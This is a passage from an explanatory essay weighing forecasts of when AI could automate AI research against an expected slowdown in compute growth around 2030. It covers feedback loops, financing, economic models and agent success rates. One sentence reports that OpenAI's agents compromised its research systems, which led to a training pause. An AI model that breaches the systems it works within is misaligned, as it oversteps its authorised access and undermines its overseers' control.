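In the same follow-up essay, he asks whether very large numbers of AI agents could make up for a weak loop. He finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the gains often shrink quickly or stop. If he is right, forecasts that count on millions of automated researchers overestimate how much those researchers would contribute. The Navier–Stokes solution seems to count against his view, though, because many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents.

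Naam says that his calibration could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He would revise it if new measurements changed the inputs. A breakthrough in how well agents divide a problem among themselves would also matter, although he suspects that the structure of machine learning problems may limit how well they can do so. He proposes newly released data from Anthropic as a test.

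### Replies to Naam

Some of the doubts come from Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, who built the model. In a note for METR (2026), they call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper also reports ample evidence that AI's contribution to research has been rising, so a loop that is too weak today may become strong enough later.

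Others object to Naam's measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. For the same models, the prediction is 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. For the best models available in September, benchmark scores imply tasks of 26.7 hours, while the companies' own data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

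Critics replied that ECI, the measure used to make the prediction, may not be ideal, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because if a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any length. But they can't explain the whole gap, because they would also have to be common among short tasks to make it this large.

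Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. The main evidence on this came after his September estimate, when METR reported a twofold speedup at Anthropic in November 2026. According to the passage Smith quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

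If AI's share of that speedup came from feedback and lasted, the table's formula would give a loop strength of about 0.44. That is well above Naam's range but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. The estimate could be too high, because a one-time jump in how useful AI is to researchers can raise the pace for a while even when the loop is weak.

Naam was not persuaded. He complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and he asks Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI does. Without that data, outsiders can't run his calculation for Anthropic, where the loop appears to be strongest.

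### Longer timelines

Some sceptics expect full automation to take decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or around 2045, for AI to be able to do all remote work. He contrasted this with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, they say an intelligence explosion is implausible but expect explosive economic growth, with the economy eventually doubling every year.

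The two positions are compatible if compute and broad deployment drive progress more than research labour does. AI that does useful work throughout the economy earns money for more chips, which make better AI possible. A company that only added automated researchers would soon lack the compute to run enough experiments. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, growth in output can pay for enough compute and data to sustain an acceleration even when the software loop can't.

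Compute could set the pace of AI progress even if AI research is automated well before compute growth slows. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* considers a scenario where AI systems that learn slowly reach human level between 2028 and 2032, before the main slowdown in building data centres. Industrial growth would then make the cycle of building new models a thousand times faster by about 2050. The essay treats this timeline as an upper limit, because someone could at any time invent AI that learns quickly.

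Erdil's date could still prove correct, and so could the one he attributed to Amodei, which falls between spring 2027 and spring 2028. But the evidence from Anthropic contradicts any version of this view in which automated research labour adds little until AI has spread through the economy. AI is already speeding up AI research, even though remote work is far from fully automated. The evidence is weaker against the claim that research depends on compute, because Anthropic's compute was still growing while its progress accelerated. Nobody has yet seen what automated researchers achieve when compute stops growing.

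### What would have to be true

- Better ideas and smaller tests cannot make up for most of the experiments that scarce chips prevent.
- Past software progress depended heavily on growth in compute, so it will slow when that growth does.
- Ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add to research effort.
- AI continues to do some essential parts of research badly for long enough to hold back the rest.
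- The self-improvement loop stays too weak to sustain itself even as models improve.
- The speedup at Anthropic levels off, or proves to have depended on the company's growing supply of chips.
- For the longest timelines, AI must spread widely through the economy before it can pay for the compute that full automation requires.

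## The view that partial automation keeps compute growing

A third view is that the date of the compute slowdown depends on how useful AI becomes, though forecasts often treat it as fixed. AI that can do only part of people's work still earns money, and developers spend much of that money on chips. If AI keeps getting more useful, compute will keep growing for longer, which leaves more time to automate AI research before the slowdown.

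Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. You and Bye (2026) call this the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Unlike the software feedback loop, it adds chips, and it can run even if AI does no research. For example, the fees from an AI system that handles insurance claims help pay for the next cluster.

### From better models to more chips

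The first step of the loop, from better models to more revenue, happened on a large scale in 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to set off a jump in sales. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth was speeding up.

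More useful AI also makes each chip worth more. A chip that runs a good coding agent can save a programmer hours of work, so developers will pay more to rent it than if it ran a worse model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, most likely because of purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Demand also exceeded what Anthropic could serve, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages.

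Revenue arrives too late to pay for all of this, because a data centre costs money for years before it earns any. Lenders cover the shortfall if they expect the revenue to come. In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that project.

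About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of it. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise. They asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, partly because they would also be repaid last. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to limit the leading developers' compute.

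The loop closes when developers use the new chips to make better models. It would weaken at this step if customers took nearly all of the chips.

### What developers spend on compute

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, but OpenAI started from a higher level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

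Anthropic's accounts show how closely compute follows revenue. The company earned $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter and spent nearly three fifths of it on compute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts that quarter, and that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

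Anthropic has also promised to buy far more. In April 2026 it agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). By November its purchase and lease commitments came to $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside that total.

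The $895.4 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on revenue to rise a lot. But growth slowed in that quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. Long commitments keep compute growing while sales rise, but they would make a fall in sales much more damaging.

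The companies that own most of the data centres are also spending more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The analyst firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Spending would grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, so growth would slow even in this optimistic forecast, which TrendForce made before AI shares fell in November.

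### Investment in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which investment in AI depends on what automation will eventually be worth. A single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner can invest in chips, in research on chips and software, or in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

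Investment in chips and research raises effective compute. Past a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in effective training compute lets AI do the same additional share of the economy's tasks, until it can do all of them. The compute not used for training runs "digital workers" that do the automated tasks. This raises output, and the planner invests part of the gain in more compute.

In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring, so it spends heavily before AI earns much. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* why this can be worthwhile. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work, and AI could eventually do much of that work, so bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth trillions of dollars.

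The cost of building quickly holds the planner back. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the cost of adding compute within a year works out as:

cost = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a)

Here x is the added compute as a multiple of the existing stock. The cost is a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at normal prices, and a and χ set how steeply it rises. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2 because chip factories take years to build and their equipment is hard to get. With the illustrative values a = 1 and χ = 3, a world that adds as much compute in a year as it already has pays 2.3 times the normal price for every chip. If it adds twice as much as it has, it pays 4.3 times the normal price.

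Epoch AI found that investment in compute could still exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, with most of it coming before AI produced much value. With the model's default settings, the planner's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

Epoch AI also built a version of its model in which the planner is unsure how far automation can go. In one test, the planner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The pessimistic and optimistic cases look identical until AI reaches 30%. If AI then goes further, the planner rules out the pessimistic case and has reason to invest more. Real investors may behave similarly, because each job that AI learns to do gives them less reason to expect automation to stop there. Partial automation can therefore attract much more money than it earns.

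This uncertainty and the assumption that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research together lower the planner's initial investment to about 15% of world output. Actual spending on AI in 2026 is close to 1%. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, but they suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that AI can cheaply take over physical work, or follow convention. Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions.

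GATE is therefore good evidence that heavy spending can make sense long before full automation, but poor evidence of how much investors will spend. Its single planner also has no competitors or lenders to satisfy. Real companies might spend less because rivals would share the benefits, or more because they fear falling behind. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper that infers AI companies' expectations from their spending. This analysis suggests that they are already spending as if a boom were coming, although it relies on assumptions about market power and the cost of building.

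### Better chips and more chip factories

AI could also add compute more directly, by improving chips or helping to make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes two hardware feedback loops alongside the software one. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

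| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making enough of the new chips (many months) | about 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | about 80% |

The paper calls these odds very rough, and the estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops have better odds because their returns look higher. In the past, each doubling of total research effort on chips has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In production, twice as many robots could build about twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials didn't run short.

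Both hardware loops would probably start later than the software loop. AI developers can collect data on every step of their own researchers' work, whereas chip engineers work at other companies and learn much of their craft from older colleagues. Testing new chip technology also requires physical equipment. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

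When AI designs a better chip, the benefit spreads slowly because it reaches only newly made chips, while better software improves every chip already in use. Suppose a developer owns 100 chips and buys 30 more in a year. If software becomes twice as efficient, the 130 chips do the work of 260 old ones. If the 30 new chips are twice as fast instead, the 130 chips do the work of 160 old ones. The slower a developer's stock of chips grows, the longer a better design takes to add much computing power.

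Better chips help much sooner when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled because newer models were more powerful. Chip design is also office work, so AI could speed it up before being able to automate it fully.

A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so even if robots could start on one in 2028, it would add no chips until the early 2030s unless AI also shortened construction. The production loop is therefore more likely to end a slowdown in compute growth around 2030 than to prevent it.

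### What money cannot speed up

The compute feedback loop also has delays. A company can use its 2026 revenue to rent existing chips within weeks, but not to finish a large data centre that year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion cluster, which will take four to five years from plan to completion. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributed to outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

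Memory chips, which every AI server needs, are scarce too. If their makers can't expand production quickly, a developer that offers more money mostly takes memory away from phones, computers and rival developers. This can help AI grow for a while, but it also raises the price of each new server. A dollar of AI revenue then buys less compute, and part of the growth in spending only covers higher prices.

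### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investor confidence weakened just as the developers' commitments reached their largest size. Technology shares fell in October over the debt companies had taken on to build AI (CBS News, *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street*). In the early November midterm elections, American voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data centres. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

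The companies that borrow to build data centres suffered most. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), shares in CoreWeave, which rents chips to Anthropic among others, fell 12% that day, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record. Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2–2.5%. Interest rates had also risen in late summer. Epoch AI concluded before most of this that financing would not be the first limit. That conclusion now looks more likely to hold for developers with rich partners than for those that depend on smaller data-centre companies.

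Falling share prices do not stop construction by themselves. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who still expects large technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. But he now expects growth in that spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, and he estimates that at least 10% of the AI data centres planned in the United States will never go ahead.

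Analysts at the bank UBS think construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. If yearly additions were otherwise growing 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have recently, losing 30% of one year's additions would delay the expansion by about five months. The delay would be longer if growth had already slowed or if the pauses continued. It would be shorter if developers built elsewhere, which Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, says every large data-centre company is now considering.

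Governments could also limit AI development itself, for instance by capping the size of training runs. Companies could still earn money from existing models and buy chips to run them, but the chips would no longer lead to much better models. Investors who expect such a cap might cut spending years before it takes effect.

### How long the loop could postpone the slowdown

The rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflects a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15–20% of all AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. They can therefore grow faster than the industry for some years, but not indefinitely. Suppose they have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's stock triples:

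share after five years = 20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%

If the world's stock of compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for the latest year, the companies most likely to automate research would need all of it in less than four years. They would run out sooner if Google, Meta and others also expanded their shares. Until then, partial automation can keep these companies' compute growing quickly, even if growth in the world's total has already slowed.

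After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to expand just as fast. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. If prices keep improving at the recent rate, spending would have to grow about 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $6 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 5–8% of today's world output. That is well below the 15–24% that GATE's planner would invest at the start, but Epoch AI thinks the real world could afford such growth only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

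## When AI systems could do AI research on their own

The three views differ first on how soon AI will be able to do AI research without people. Most recent forecasts fall between 2027 and the early 2030s, so some put automation well before the expected compute slowdown and others shortly after. The forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters use different milestones, from AI that does research under supervision to AI that makes human researchers unnecessary.

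### The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027

The earliest of these dates comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026. Its milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company reaches, roughly, when it would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Lifland and colleagues all expect this in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously expected it sooner than the others, but gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

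Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the present speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research productivity from each point on the ECI scale | July or December 2027 |
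| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence, much of it from Anthropic. For example, the group derived its figure for the present speedup from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and Anthropic's redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check.

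The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Such a large speedup was very unlikely under the AI Futures Model, so this method discards nearly all of the model's runs and relies on the most extreme ones. Those runs are a poor guide to the date if METR's estimate is too high, or if progress sped up for reasons that the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had been wrong. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May 2026, the date moved later.

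The group had already been moving its forecasts to earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August the group changed how it estimates that date. It had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the labour uplift from AI in coding, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI. They subtract 1 from the uplift and estimate how long the remainder takes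 to double. If engineers go from working 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast in six months, the remainder has doubled from 0.5 to 1. At that rate, it would reach 2 after another six months, and engineers would work three times as fast.

Comparing actual progress with the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, gives a somewhat later range. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Slower growth in compute and staff would delay it, and help from AI would bring it forward.

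All of the group's 2027 dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but someone could. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks that summer after its agents compromised its research systems. A pause that short hardly affects the forecast, while a one-year pause would move SAR from 2027 to 2028, still before most estimates of when compute growth will slow.

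### OpenAI's goal for March 2028

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company wrote that it was making strong progress towards this. By its own measurements, it had just met an earlier goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

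A company's target is weaker evidence than an independent forecast, although OpenAI says it met its previous target on time. More importantly, the current target is for an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach it while people still decide what to study and which results to believe. That would be partial automation as defined earlier, and full automation could still come after compute growth slows, even if OpenAI meets its deadline.

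People make nearly all of those decisions at OpenAI now. To see what researchers use agents for, the company sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

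### METR's simpler model

The latest of the three dates comes from Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa objected to how much the larger model relied on time horizons. One assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the larger model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

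Kwa's first equation gives the speed at which software improves:

speed of software improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute, and S is how efficient software already is. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

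People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so dividing L by 1 − f gives the labour available for each of those tasks. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as much. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its own tasks quickly enough that people never have to wait for it.

The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

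f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how steeply the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute. That share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecasts 99% automation instead of full automation.

Kwa chose most of the values by educated guess. He assumed that at the start of 2026, AI could do 25–50% of the tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Going from 50% to 73% of the tasks would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, which corresponds to a 1/v of 1.5 to 4.2.

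The model's inputs include a slowdown in compute growth. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Its growth then falls to twofold a year in 2030 and declines gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.

A rough calculation using the midpoint of each range shows where the date comes from. If f is the share of tasks AI can do, f / (1 − f) is 0.6 when that share is 37.5% and 99 when it is 99%.

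required increase in f / (1 − f) = 99 / 0.6 = 165-fold

required increase in effective compute = 165^2.85 ≈ 2 million-fold

growth in effective compute = 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year

time needed = log 2,000,000 / log 13 ≈ 5.7 years

That gives the second half of 2031. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year at the start of 2029 and software kept improving at the same rate, the date would be about nine months later, in mid-2032. The delay is short because AI would have made more than half of the necessary progress before compute growth slowed.

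In the full model, slower compute growth also slows software progress, because research output depends much more on compute than on labour. With the middle values, doubling compute raises research output by about 61%, while doubling labour raises it by about 16%. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation makes research only 2.4 times as productive if chips and staff stay the same. Kwa's model is therefore largely consistent with the sceptics' argument that research depends on compute, but AI in the model still reaches 99% automation only a few years after compute growth starts to slow.

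According to METR, the date depends most on β and v. Automation would come after 2036 only if improvements quickly got harder to find and each gain in effective compute also brought little automation. Some of Kwa's other assumptions are deliberately conservative. For example, he leaves out any separate improvement in research taste, which produces much of the rapid progress in the AI Futures Model. However, he spent about 15 hours on the work and doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, since AI did little AI research before 2025.

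Newer evidence would bring the date forward. Even with the largest effect of labour that Kwa allows, AI would have to do about 78% of the research tasks to produce the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic, and with the middle values, 92%. Starting from those shares in November 2026, and with effective compute still growing 13-fold a year, AI would reach 99% between spring 2029 and mid-2030, about when compute growth should slow.

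It is hard to believe that AI already does 78–92% of the research tasks at any company, given how often OpenAI's agents still fail. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, but extra labour may also help research more than Kwa assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

### How often agents complete research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well AI does real research tasks. In November 2026 it updated them in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

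| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. That code matters a great deal for the software feedback loop, because making it more efficient would let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips.

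These figures are inexact. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task in its September figures had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks as they got better, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents do well.

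The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold in seven months for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. If this trend is real and continues at the same pace, agents would complete 90% of both kinds by early 2028, close to OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, and 99% during 2029. Two measurements are very little evidence for a trend, but they are compatible with AI doing nearly all research tasks that take up to a day by the end of 2029.

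Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's figures. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict. An 80% threshold is more relevant to full automation than a 50% one, because somebody has to find and repair every failure. In OpenAI's September figures, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

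### How reliable the time-horizon trend is

Many forecasts of automation, including some that Naam criticises, start from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every four months. Two reanalyses in autumn 2026 tested how far forecasters can trust this trend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If the horizons double every four months, an error of that size would move a forecast by only about five months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not check.

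*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether longer tasks are steadily harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid gains in the easier range are weak evidence of how fast AI will move from tasks that take hours to tasks that take weeks.

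Neither problem seems large enough to determine whether automation comes before 2030. A bigger uncertainty is whether an AI system that completes such tasks can also carry out a research project.

### Why projects are harder than tasks

A project fails more often than its parts because many things have to go right. To improve a model, researchers at OpenAI have to design the change, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and add the result to a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. If each step succeeds independently and nobody repairs a failure, the chance of finishing the project is the success rate multiplied by itself once for every step:

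| Success rate on each task | Project of 5 tasks | Project of 10 tasks | Project of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| 79% | 31% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Failures matter less in actual projects, because an agent that notices one can try again. A crashed program is easy to notice, but a flawed experiment that gives a plausible result is much harder to catch, and everything that follows from it will be wrong too. How well agents check their own work therefore matters as much as how often they succeed the first time.

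Success rates on tasks also don't measure all of a researcher's work. A researcher who gives an agent a three-hour task has already decided that the task is worth doing and what a good result would look like. Afterwards, the researcher decides what to do with the result. An AI system that replaced the researcher would have to make those decisions too.

Current training methods do less to improve decisions such as which research direction to pursue. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Success in choosing a research direction is both hard to define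 and slow to confirm.

### Tests of open-ended research

AI has done much worse on the few tests of open-ended research than the task figures would suggest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on tasks with checkable answers continued along an exponential trend.

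Models did poorly, by contrast, on the judgement tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own research, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is more relevant to automating AI research, because designing a useful evaluation requires working out what is worth measuring, and there is no answer key for that.

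In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on complete research projects. They gave the agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published, so the agents could not look them up. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. The agents could therefore do the lower levels of research work in Toner and colleagues' scheme, but they did not produce research that experts would accept.

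Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original researchers may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Still, the failures match what METR found with a different method. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that this weakness doesn't show up in benchmarks because they consist of narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. It also argues that success on these benchmarks has led people to think automated AI research is imminent.

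These tests are strong evidence that the models available in mid-2026 could not replace researchers. They are weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because each measured ability at one time, not how fast it was improving. The tests also covered public models, while METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on what happens inside the company. After reading the assessment, Davidson concluded that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

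Whether automation arrives before 2030 therefore depends largely on how AI acquires judgement. In Kwa's model, AI becomes able to do every kind of research task as effective compute grows, so it would eventually acquire judgement too. If judgement came last, that would probably not happen until 2032 or later. But if judgement requires a new way of training models on problems without checkable answers, more compute alone may not produce it. People would probably have to invent much of that method themselves, and nobody can predict the date by extending trends in coding.

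## How much training compute an automated researcher needs

If more training can give AI the judgement it lacks, the date of full automation depends on how much training that takes. Forecasters have estimated this by comparing AI with the brain, by guessing how much more compute full automation needs than partial automation, and by extending trends in what AI can do. Their central estimates range from about 50 times to hundreds of millions of times the effective compute of today's best model.

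Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, so an estimate in FLOP has to state which year's algorithms it assumes. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of late 2020 would take about 10²⁷ with those of late 2026. Most of the estimates are for AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work in the economy, so AI that only had to do AI research might need less.

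### Brains and evolution

Early forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec asked when computers would match the brain's operations per second. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the brain's abilities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that her estimate assumes the machine-learning architectures available that year.

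Cotra used several comparisons, called "biological anchors". The simplest is a human lifetime of learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs now use about a thousand times as much, and AI still can't replace researchers, so this anchor is too low for current algorithms.

Other anchors assume that a brain-sized model learns much less efficiently than a child. The training compute then depends on how long the model must run on each example. Increasing that time from ten seconds to a month raises the compute by about five orders of magnitude. The most extreme anchor is the number of operations performed by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted average, from which Epoch AI takes a central estimate of about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP and a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

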